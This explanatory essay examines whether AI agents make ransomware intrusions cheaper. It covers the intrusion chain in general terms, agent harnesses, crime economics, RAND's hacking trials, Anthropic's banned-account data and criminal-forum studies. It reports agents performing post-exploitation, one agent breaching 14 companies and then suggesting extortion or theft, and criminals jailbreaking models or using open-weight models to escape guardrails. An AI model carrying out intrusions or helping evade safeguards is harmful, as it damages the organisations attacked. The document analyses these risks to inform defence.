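# AI agents and the cost of breaking into ordinary organisations

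## How a commodity intrusion works and what a local agent can do in it

A commodity intrusion is a break-in for profit against whichever organisation is easy to enter, using tools and access that criminals can buy or download. The form that matters for most businesses is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, often while threatening to publish whatever they copied first. After getting in, someone has to find a way around an unfamiliar network, gain control of it and locate the data and backups that will determine whether the victim pays. This work, called post-exploitation, has long needed a person with some skill. AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a computer, can now do part of it. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a gang that gave agents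 stolen logins and let them work towards control of its victims' networks. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes an intrusion in which a human operator and an agent divided the work.

How much this changes the economics of the crime depends on what share of an intruder's costs came from post-exploitation, and on what else has to go right before the intruder makes any money.

### From a stolen password to a ransom

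An invented company can serve as an example. It makes kitchen fittings and has 300 employees, a few hundred computers on one office network, a remote-access service for people working from home, and a three-person IT team that handles security when it has time. No criminal has singled it out. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, describes most break-ins as opportunistic. Criminals gain access on a large scale and only afterwards look for victims worth extorting.

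The intrusion starts on an employee's home computer, where password-stealing malware copies the login for the company's remote-access service. The thief sells the login in a batch with many others to an access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access. The broker tests which logins still work, discards those that lead only to private individuals, estimates how many machines each remaining network has, looks the companies up in business databases and advertises the better ones. The fittings company is among them because a password alone is enough to log in. This is not unusual. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites British government figures in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, a second check on top of the password.

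An affiliate buys the login. Affiliates carry out intrusions with a ransomware group's software and share the ransom with the group. They do most of the post-exploitation, which begins with exploration. Logged in as an ordinary employee, the affiliate needs to find out what machines exist, where the company keeps its files and backups, who the administrators are and what security software is running.

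The affiliate cannot do much damage with an ordinary employee's account, so they next look for an exposed administrator's password or a system that nobody has updated, either of which could give them higher privileges. Their goal is an account that controls the whole network. This search tends to alternate with lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, because each new machine may hold the password to the next. Many of the tools for these stages come from legitimate system administration or security testing, so defenders cannot simply ban them. Someone still has to know how to use them, and the NCSC remarks that many criminals are not experts in conducting attacks.

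The affiliate then steals data, copying out payroll records, customer contracts and whatever else the company would hate to see published. Some intruders stop there and extort with the data alone. The affiliate in our example goes on to encrypt the company's data, using software that the ransomware group has built for this victim. The software has its own key and usually also deletes any local backups it can reach. Post-exploitation ends with encryption, which is often when the victim first learns that anything has happened.

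The remaining work is closer to running a business. The affiliate negotiates through a communications platform provided by the group, setting a short deadline and threatening to publish stolen data on the group's leak site. If the company pays, it does so in cryptocurrency, which launderers split up and pass through several exchanges before anyone can spend it. The group keeps a share, which was roughly 45%, according to the NCSC, before competition between groups brought it down.

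One person can fill several of these roles, and groups divide the work differently. The Conti ransomware group kept most of the work in-house and paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. Under any arrangement, somebody has to pay for the hours of work between the first login and the encryption, through a wage or a share of the ransom.

### How a local agent works

A local agent consists of a language model, which can only take in and produce text, and an ordinary program that developers call a harness. The harness can read files and run commands on the computer where it runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent joins the two, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same design.

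The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model produces either a final answer or a proposed action, such as listing the contents of a folder. If the model proposes an action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model's output contains no action. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

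The program can check the model's proposal before acting on it. It can ask a person for approval, block certain actions, or stop after a set number of rounds or after spending a set amount of money. According to Anthropic, when the program blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. A failed command has a similar effect, because the error message becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next proposal.

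Anthropic illustrates the loop with a programming task in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and runs the tests again. Exploring a network is the part of the affiliate's job that fits this loop best. An intruder runs a command, reads the output, decides what looks promising and tries again, and many of the attempts fail. Long jobs fit the loop less well. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the record of a session exceeds that limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit a detail that matters later. A model could help draft negotiation messages, but cashing out requires accounts, launderers and some trust between criminals, which an agent can't obtain by running commands on the victim's computers.

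What an agent gives an intruder depends on whose agent it is. An attacker-run agent runs on the intruder's own equipment and reaches the fittings company through the purchased login. An installed agent is one that the company already had, say on the laptop of an employee who writes software for the factory. According to Anthropic, such an agent can run any command that the user could run. An intruder who takes over that laptop and can give the agent instructions therefore gets both the employee's access and a capable assistant, and the company pays for the model.

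It also matters where the model runs. Requests to a hosted model pass through its provider's machines, where the provider can apply guardrails, which are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop harmful use. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on owned or rented hardware without the developer's supervision. The harness is chosen separately from the model. Bolin notes that OpenAI's program works with any service that accepts the same form of request, so a user who loses access to one model may be able to keep the agent and switch to another.

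### The intruder's sum

Economists of crime start from a simple rule, which Murphy and Stone state in terms of the marginal dollar: if a dollar more spent on attacking brings back less than a dollar, the attack does not happen. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, wrote the rule for ransomware as px > c, where x is the payment, c is the cost of an attack and p is the chance that the attack succeeds multiplied by the chance that the victim then pays. With the cost split into its parts, an attempt is worth making when

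chance of success × chance of payment × payment > access + labour + overheads

The intruder bears the right-hand side on every attempt, failures included, and collects only from the minority of victims who pay.

Some real values help. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives a payment rate of 28%, a median payment of $59,565 and an average access price of $439. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt in five gets as far as a ransom demand and that the group keeps a fifth of what comes in. An attempt then brings the affiliate about $2,670, and after paying for access about $2,230 is left to cover labour and overheads. (The true margin is probably wider, since a few huge ransoms pull the average payment well above the median.)

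The same calculation gives the smallest ransom that makes an attempt worthwhile. If labour and overheads come to $2,000, that ransom is about $54,000. If an agent brings them down to $200, it is about $14,000, and companies that could never have paid the larger sum become worth attacking. This is Murphy and Stone's main worry about badly defended firms, which have so far relied on not being worth an attacker's time. But once labour and overheads are down to $200, access makes up more than two-thirds of the remaining cost, so further savings on labour would have little effect on the minimum ransom, while halving the payment rate would double it.

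The sum covers one attempt, but a criminal business also has fixed costs, which do not depend on the number of attempts. A marginal cost is what one more intrusion adds. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) computes profit as the ransom minus a handling cost for each victim who pays, less a fixed cost of operating the malware. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) separates the one-off cost of developing the software from a unit cost of attack effort. The skill barrier is the knowledge that a person must have or hire before an intrusion can succeed. It includes both kinds of cost, since years of learning are a fixed cost and a hired expert's hours are a marginal one. An agent could reduce either, but the criminal would have to set it up and pay for the model.

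| Term | What an agent could change |
|---|---|
| Chance of success | Could rise for a novice; could fall if a clumsy agent sets off alarms |
| Chance of payment | Slightly, by finding more damaging data or the backups; otherwise the victim decides |
| Payment (the intruder's share) | Little for a given victim; the average falls if intruders turn to smaller firms |
| Access | Not through post-exploitation, though brokers can use agents too |
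| Labour | The most direct effect: fewer hours, or cheaper people |
| Overheads | Adds the cost of the model; might lower the risk of arrest if attacks become harder to trace |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks total harm into four factors: the number of criminals, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Its nine models, based on expert estimates and tests of 2025 systems, did not identify any one of them as the main way AI adds to the harm. A lower cost per attempt would raise the first two, because more people would find the crime worth trying and would try it more often.

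### Three views, and where they part

One view is that agents have removed the skill barrier, so many more people can carry out intrusions and much smaller victims are worth attacking. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes a growing gap between what people know and what they can do, and predicts that guardrails will fail because models that people run on their own computers will have none.

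A second view is that skill was never the main constraint, because ready-made tools had already reduced the need for it, and that the real limits are administration, cashing out and competition. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI was mostly helping already skilled people do ordinary programming.

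The third view is that defenders gain as much as intruders, since the same models can find flaws, detect unusual network activity and speed up the response. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, support part of this view because they expect AI in defence to reduce the cost and impact of incidents.

The disagreement starts with how much affiliates pay for labour. If post-exploitation took up most of an affiliate's budget, an agent that does it for a few dollars changes which victims are worth attacking. If criminals could already get the work done cheaply, the agent saves them little, and which victims are worth attacking depends mainly on other factors.

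Researchers also disagree about whether results from test networks carry over to crime. Hughes and colleagues think laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide, because experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that most criminals cannot, and because an old script may be cheaper than a new agent. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that real attacks require stealth and reliability, but notes that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money. By that argument, an agent could change the economics of an intrusion by taking over only part of the work. This seems plausible for the fittings company, because hardly anyone is watching its network.

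More ransom demands may not bring in more revenue. If the number of demands doubles but the share of victims who pay halves, and the average payment stays the same, the intruders take in the same amount of money but have paid for twice as many break-ins.

The last dispute is over whether defence gets cheaper too. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) finds that attacks stop being profitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 minus the ratio of an attack's cost to its reward. If an attempt costs a tenth of what a success brings, defenders must block more than nine in ten. If the cost halves, they must block more than nineteen in twenty. Defensive AI would have to deliver that improvement just to keep up, and in the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more investment in defence also raises the return on AI that erodes defences. The Five Eyes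 cyber security agencies expect AI to help defence "over time", but they expect what frontier models can do to change within months, not years. A company with three IT staff also gains nothing from better defensive tools until somebody there installs them.

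## The view that agents have removed the skill barrier

The case for this view starts from a distinction between skill (what a person has learned to do) and ability (what they can do with the tools at hand). An affiliate who has spent years learning how office networks work has the skill to explore the fittings company's network. Somebody who knows nothing about networks but has an agent that can explore them has only the ability, but the company suffers the same break-in. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in the essay on Schneier on Security that skill and ability were the same thing for most of human history and that computers separated them.

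### Ability without skill

Schneier begins in 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He writes that some of this was bravado, but that doing real damage did take skill. "Script kiddies", hackers' scornful name for people who ran attack tools written by others, needed much less skill. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and on Schneier's account agents continue this decades-old trend.

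Agents also remove a limit of older tools. A script carries out only the steps its author foresaw, so if the network differs from what the author expected, the person running the script has to work out why it failed. An agent receives the error message and proposes something else. This matters most in post-exploitation, because no two victims' networks are quite alike.

Schneier also worries about who the new attackers would be. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, but very few do it, which he credits to long training that teaches a code of ethics along with the knowledge. Someone who gets the ability from a tool skips that training. A reader commenting under the essay as Winter argues that years of study also put off people with poor impulse control, and that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous. Both explanations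 imply that a tool which replaces the training lets in people whom the training kept out. The comparison fits ransomware less well than medicine, because affiliates never needed a licence and the skilled ones evidently learned without acquiring the ethics.

Schneier expects other safeguards to fail along with guardrails. He thinks having hosted models report malicious users to the authorities would gain "a few months at best", because criminals can run their own models. Developers cannot leave out the dangerous knowledge either, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Much of this depends on his claim that small, cheap models, especially several working together, are already as good as the best ones. The claim looks too strong for a model working alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, only Claude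 Mythos finished when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, although a cheap harness then closed the gap.

Another of Schneier's readers, posting anonymously, objects that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. This is a fair point about a thousand people running the same script, but a weaker one about agents, which can vary their approach. It also doesn't apply to companies whose defences would not have stopped the first attacker. Those companies have relied on nobody trying to attack them, which becomes less likely as the number of attackers grows.

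### RAND's trial and its retest

Schneier concedes that all these systems work better for skilled attackers, so his argument needs evidence about unskilled ones. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran the same set of hacking challenges twice and got very different results.

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the earlier study, a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without them. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.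 They formed three attack chains, each covering an entire operation. Participants had up to eight hours.

The chatbots made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the study's gains were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

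That is weaker evidence against the view than it sounds, because a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If novices made up half of the participants, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The margin of error on the difference between those groups would be around 20 percentage points, so even a true gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance. The trial does show that, at least for chatbots of that period, access to a model was not enough to get most novices through a difficult attack.

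Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The model gave them some basic knowledge, or perhaps just the motivation to continue, but didn't make them much better at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though again without statistical significance. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-ups.

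A novice using a chatbot has to understand the advice, carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice back, and each takes some skill. RAND next tried a local agent, which does most of these steps itself.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe the retest in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people gave only a little guidance and minimal oversight to get round processes that had hung.

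| | Trial, 2025–26 | Retest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | Claude Code |
| Form of AI | Chatbots | Local agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Human contribution | Everything except the chatbot's advice | Simple prompts and help with hung processes |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished them | The agent solved them all |

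This is the best experimental evidence for the view, and the agent was cheap as well as fast. An average foothold costs $439, so if real networks were like these challenges, the agent's work would cost little compared with the login. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to attacks that were out of reach even for fairly technical people with 2025 chatbots. They add that installing it may still daunt some non-technical users, but that a chatbot can help them do it.

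However, the retest used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The retest also had no novices. The trial measured what people achieved with the chatbot, but in the retest researchers gave the agent the kind of instructions a novice might give and measured what it achieved. Researchers can recognise a hung process or a correct solution on sight, which a novice might not. This probably explains little of the gap, because they did so little, but a third study in which novices used agents would settle the question.

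The bigger problem is that these were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves something hidden on it. The solver knows that a way in exists, and nobody is watching, so an agent can try a hundred things noisily without penalty. Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises are close to being too easy to tell models apart, and they expect the same to happen to cyber ranges without defenders. They call for tests in which people try to detect and stop the attack. They also point out that testing offence alone leaves out whatever AI does for defenders.

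People who hold the view can answer that the fittings company has no such defenders either, so a clumsy agent may get as far there as a careful one. This argument holds for many small firms. It is weaker where security software blocks suspicious activity automatically, and it assumes that the company's network has weaknesses as convenient as those a designer puts into a challenge. RAND's researchers themselves limit the claim to unpatched systems. They think unskilled novices can exploit many of these now or will be able to very soon.

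In the retest, an agent running one model came across progress that a different model had made earlier and built on it, which saved time and money. If a company cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next intruder may likewise be able to continue from where the last one stopped.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

Experiments can't show whether criminals actually use agents this way, but Anthropic has some evidence because it investigates people who misuse its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company banned others too, but only these had enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The comparison produced 13,873 observations, covering every stage of an attack from choosing a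 target to damaging it.

They then gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including how clear the bad intent is, how skilled the person seems and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm, with the most points for coding agents and other interfaces that allow automation. The remaining 30 are for actual or potential consequences. Claude grades the user's skill from their prompts and use of tools.

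Risk formulas usually multiply their factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero, but this one adds them. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim therefore still gets a substantial score, which makes sense if the aim is to decide which accounts investigators should look at. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

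The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Skill was only weakly linked to risk. Because the risk score included skill, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of r = 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

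The range of techniques followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users applied the model to about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. The company's summary says that the work that follows a break-in used to require technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for less sophisticated people.

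The requests also moved in that direction. Account discovery, which means finding out what user accounts exist in a network, usually happens after an intruder has got in. It rose by 8.9% from one half of the year to the next, and automated copying-out of data rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of attack tools fell by 12%.

This evidence is suggestive, but none of it measures success. A weak correlation between skill and the rest of the score shows that unskilled people make requests nearly as worrying as those of skilled people, but it doesn't show whether they get as far. The skill grade is also unreliable. If a novice types a vague instruction and the agent then uses its tools expertly, a grade that takes tool use into account may be too high. Such errors tend to weaken a correlation whatever the true relationship is.

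The rise from 33% to 56% is in accounts rated "medium or higher", and hardly any were rated above medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of 11 months of the same data. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that under 1% of the 793 users in that analysis, at most seven, were rated high or critical. Nearly all of the change must therefore have been from low to medium, on a scale that Anthropic designed and applied to accounts it had selected.

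Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the increase. If investigators learned to recognise more serious misuse during the year, the later bans would look worse even if the users had not changed. They reply that the requests changed too, with more people of low and middling skill asking for help during live operations. This only partly answers the objection, because a better detector would also find more of those requests. The points added for interface probably didn't matter much. Anyone who moves from the chat window to Claude Code gains some, but users of the different interfaces had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

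The figure hardest to reconcile with the view is that only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, whereas 560 used it to develop malware. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, copying out data and damaging systems together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Guru and colleagues report that this concentration on the early stages remained stable over the year, and they call the shift towards later stages subtle. If agents had taken over post-exploitation by March 2026, one would expect it to make up a larger share of the observations.

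The true share could be higher. Anthropic can count only what people do before it closes their accounts, so someone it bans for writing malware in March isn't counted as moving through a network in April. Some of the 832 users also aren't intruders. A person who writes malware to sell has no reason to move through a network, and unless we know how many of these users got into one, we can't tell what share of intruders used Claude once inside. The data also excludes people running open-weight models. These gaps make the figure uncertain, but they don't make it evidence that agents do most of the work.

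Anthropic answers that the 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for everyone, and it expects the wider population to follow them as operational use spreads. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which gives lateral movement and similar activities some of its heaviest weights. The forecast is reasonable, especially since RAND's retest used models from around the end of the period that the accounts cover, while most people in the sample were using weaker ones.

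### What an unskilled intruder still lacks

At least one attacker seems to have used an agent to breach companies without much technical skill, as the view predicts. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports on more than 1,000 agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from a compromised server. The attacker breached at least 14 companies, mostly by giving vague instructions to the agent, which worked out what to look for, got in and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability he seemed to lack.

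However, he may not have made any money. The logs contain no sign that he sold the data, extorted anyone or stole funds, although the agent eventually suggested ways to do all three. He also asked it to improve his CV, which included his full name and helped the researchers identify him. The case is good evidence that an unskilled person can now break into companies, but it does little to show that such a person can run a criminal business. In the intruder's sum, the agent raised his chance of success and cut his labour, but his chance of payment may have stayed at zero and his risk of arrest was probably higher than a professional's.

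Some evidence also suggests that agents widen the gap between skilled and unskilled people. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. In RAND's trial, by contrast, the novices appeared to gain more.

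The two results may be compatible. A chatbot can get a beginner started, while an agent working on a hard problem produces a lot of output, and an expert is better at noticing when it is taking a wrong approach. If so, the value of expertise depends on how often the agent needs correcting. In RAND's retest it hardly ever did. On a harder or better defended network it might need correcting often, and skill would matter again.

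Something similar applies to the harness, the software around the model. Guru and colleagues found that their highest-scoring case, a state-sponsored espionage campaign, stood out because its harness let the model chain many stages of an attack together with little human input. The number of techniques it used was unremarkable. Building such a harness takes skill, so the barrier may have moved from knowing how to explore a network to knowing how to build an agent that can. Guru and colleagues expect this to be temporary, because low-skill users will be able to build and run expert-level harnesses themselves. Booz Allen's result gives them some support, since a cheap harness was enough to close the gap between models. Once one person has built a harness, others can also copy it, as happened with the script kiddies' tools.

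Most of what the banned users wanted already existed in some form. Verizon compared the AI-assisted malware and tools in Anthropic's data with known malware and found that the median technique had 55 existing examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one example or none. Verizon's researchers concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, though they added, according to CGTN (2026), that this assessment might already be obsolete.

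People who hold this view can accept all of that, because breaking into the fittings company does not take a new technique. A beginner with 55 programs to choose from still has to pick one, adapt it to the network and work out what to do when it fails, and an agent can now do those things. How much this helps a criminal depends on how hard it was to get the same help before from a better tool, a forum or someone they hired.

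## The view that skill was never the main constraint

Hughes and colleagues think that this help was already cheap before language models existed and that administration, cashing out and competition hold criminals back more than lack of skill does.

People who hold this view point to the history of cybercrime. In the 1980s and early 1990s, hackers built their own tools, so only a few people could do much damage. Skilled people later began selling tools, but these were hard to use, so a second business developed in helping customers set them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to sell a complete service, known as cybercrime-as-a-service. An affiliate who gets ransomware from a group and a login from an access broker is using two such services, and needs to know much less than a hacker did in 1990.

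Much of the remaining work is dull. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe an industry that gives tedious maintenance and infrastructure jobs to badly paid contractors. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is nevertheless reported as sophisticated, and argue that incentives encourage people to describe routine events this way. The fittings company, for example, protected its remote access with only a password, so it has an incentive to tell its customers that the attacker was highly skilled.

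The argument fits some crimes better than others. A customer who rents an attack that floods a website with traffic needs almost no skill, because the seller does everything. Post-exploitation, the work that follows a break-in, is harder to sell as a ready-made service. A ransomware affiliate can buy the login and the encryption software, but someone still has to explore each victim's network. Skill probably remained expensive at this stage, if it did anywhere in ransomware.

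### Six stages of a criminal business

To judge what AI might change, Hughes and colleagues use a model from *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues. The model treats criminals as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a new kind of crime into six stages. Post-exploitation agents fit into these stages as follows.

| Stage | Question | Post-exploitation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before anyone can start? | Capable models, harnesses and stolen logins, all of which exist |
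| Barriers to entry | What must a newcomer have or know? | Less knowledge of networks, but still a login, a model and a way to launder money |
| Pathways to scale | How can a trial become a business? | One person could run several intrusions at once |
| Bottlenecks | What slows growth? | Negotiation, cashing out and replacing closed accounts |
| Defenders | Why don't they stop it? | Hardly anyone watches small companies' networks, though model providers can ban users |
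| Saturation | What finally limits growth? | Competition for logins and for victims able to pay |

RAND's retest, in which an agent solved every challenge with simple prompts, covers the second stage and perhaps the third. A criminal business also has to complete the other stages. Suppose an affiliate used to break into two companies a month and can now break into ten, but has time to negotiate with only three. The agent has then made break-ins five times as fast but raised the affiliate's output by only half.

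Saturation could also take away part of the gain. In the earlier example an agent saved the affiliate $1,800 per attempt. An affiliate with that saving can afford to pay more than $439 for a login, but so can every rival with an agent. Unless the supply of good logins grows, the brokers will end up with much of the money. (Brokers can use agents too, so it may well grow.)

Criminals also find it harder than other entrepreneurs to pay for experiments, because they can't raise venture capital and have to fund any new product from their profits. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson's group compares them to people running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They are therefore likely to do little original research, but their lack of funding is a weak reason to expect them to ignore agents, since the models in RAND's retest cost less than $20.

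### What people wrote on the forums

Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes between which the effect of AI might fall. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents do most of the work of a criminal gang and one person can run the whole operation. In the second, "vibercrime", AI speeds up some tasks and may bring in more beginners, but the criminal business stays much as it was. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing the software you want to a model and paying little attention to the code.

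The researchers looked for signs of either in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum and chat posts. They searched for AI-related words in threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and found 97,895 threads. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 from a sample spread across topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked because they seemed to be about vibe coding or its use in hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

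About a fifth of the threads the model picked were irrelevant, and its more detailed labels were almost always wrong, including the label for people who said AI had helped them past a barrier. The researchers therefore couldn't count these people, and they based their conclusions on their own reading of the threads. The random samples were essential because the model's selection made vibe coding look much more common than it was.

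Novices were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no guardrails. But they mostly asked for free access, and there was no significant evidence that the tools taught them anything or helped them build something that worked. People claiming to have developed one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful for malware. Many also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them, as much as they wanted the knowledge.

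Experienced users got more out of AI. It saved them time looking up error messages or consulting cheatsheets, though much of this work was ordinary programming for legitimate jobs and hobbies. Several said you have to know enough to notice when the code is wrong. When one user posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware from security software, another replied that malware like this would give threat analysts little work.

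The researchers found almost no discussion on these forums of agents running the logistics of cybercrime, and nobody selling AI services to set up servers, spread malware or cash out. AI had made much more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, all of which criminals had already automated heavily.

Guardrails worked better than Hughes and colleagues expected. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its guardrails) had become hard to find and often stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower, generally much worse, and needed a lot of computing power. The forum evidence suggests that the escape from guardrails that Schneier predicts had real drawbacks in 2025, although these shrink as open-weight models improve.

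The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Everyone was now expected to use AI for coding, so it gave nobody much of an advantage. Members discussed agents in some threads, mostly for boring maintenance and running bots.

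Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who already had skills used vibe coding effectively, even in 2026. This seems to contradict RAND's retest, but the two tasks are different. Someone who sells software has to keep it working for customers, and many of the complaints were about code that nobody understood well enough to maintain. An intruder at the fittings company needs the agent's work to succeed only once, so code that can't be maintained is no problem if the intruder leaves before it fails. The forum evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that AI doesn't turn beginners into software sellers than for the claim that it doesn't turn them into intruders.

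Forum users were also increasingly anxious about jobs. Hughes and colleagues suspect that AI's biggest effect on cybercrime may be to put legitimate programmers out of work and push some of them into crime. That would make skilled people cheaper to hire, so using an agent instead would save less money.

### Fraud on Dread

A second forum study found that talk about AI thins out towards the end of the criminal process, where the money is. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web discussion forum, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into the steps of a fraud: building technical capability, acquiring stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identities, executing the fraud against a bank, and extracting the money by laundering it. (These also number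 six, but they have nothing to do with Anderson's stages.)

They then searched for 32 AI-related expressions and found 1,102 posts and comments that used at least one. The hacking community, which represents technical capability, accounted for 682, compared with 3 for execution and 5 for extraction.

Those last two communities are small, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. They hold just under 5% of the posts and comments, so at the average rate they would have produced about 52 mentions. If we leave out the hacking community, which talks about AI far more than the others, the expected number falls to about 24. The eight actual mentions are a third of that, which is still low but a much smaller gap than the raw counts suggest.

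The first mention of AI came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the execution community and 27 months after it in the extraction community. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these figures as a preliminary estimate of how long a new technology takes to reach the later steps. But each date depends on a single post, so one launderer mentioning AI earlier could have changed the result by a year.

The evidence on cashing out from fraud applies fairly well to intrusion, since ransomware affiliates also need to launder money, and an agent that improves their hacking doesn't give them access to a launderer. Dread's users tend to specialise. Only 259 accounts were active in both execution and extraction, compared with about 892 if users had chosen their communities at random. Some people may use separate accounts for separate crimes, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

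The rest carries over less well to intrusion. Bank fraud involves nothing really equivalent to exploring an unfamiliar company's network. People talked about AI most in the hacking community, which is the closest to post-exploitation. AI posts there drew about as many replies as other posts, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that AI had become routine. So the evidence from Dread supports the claim that AI has done little for cashing out, but is of little use for judging whether it has made intrusion cheaper.

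Even the claim about cashing out is uncertain. Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI has reached a real limit, is still spreading, or just isn't discussed in semi-public spaces by people at the later steps. They expect that if AI ever becomes important to fraud operations, it will appear first in extraction, where people already discuss complicated individual cases at length. That would ease one of the bottlenecks this view depends on.

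### Old tools that still work

Criminals may ignore a new tool because the old one still makes money. Allodi and Massacci tested this idea in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), using records of attacks on more than a million systems. The great majority of attacks on each version of a program used the same flaw. Attackers used an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for two years before replacing it with a new one. How quickly new exploits appeared depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known about a flaw.

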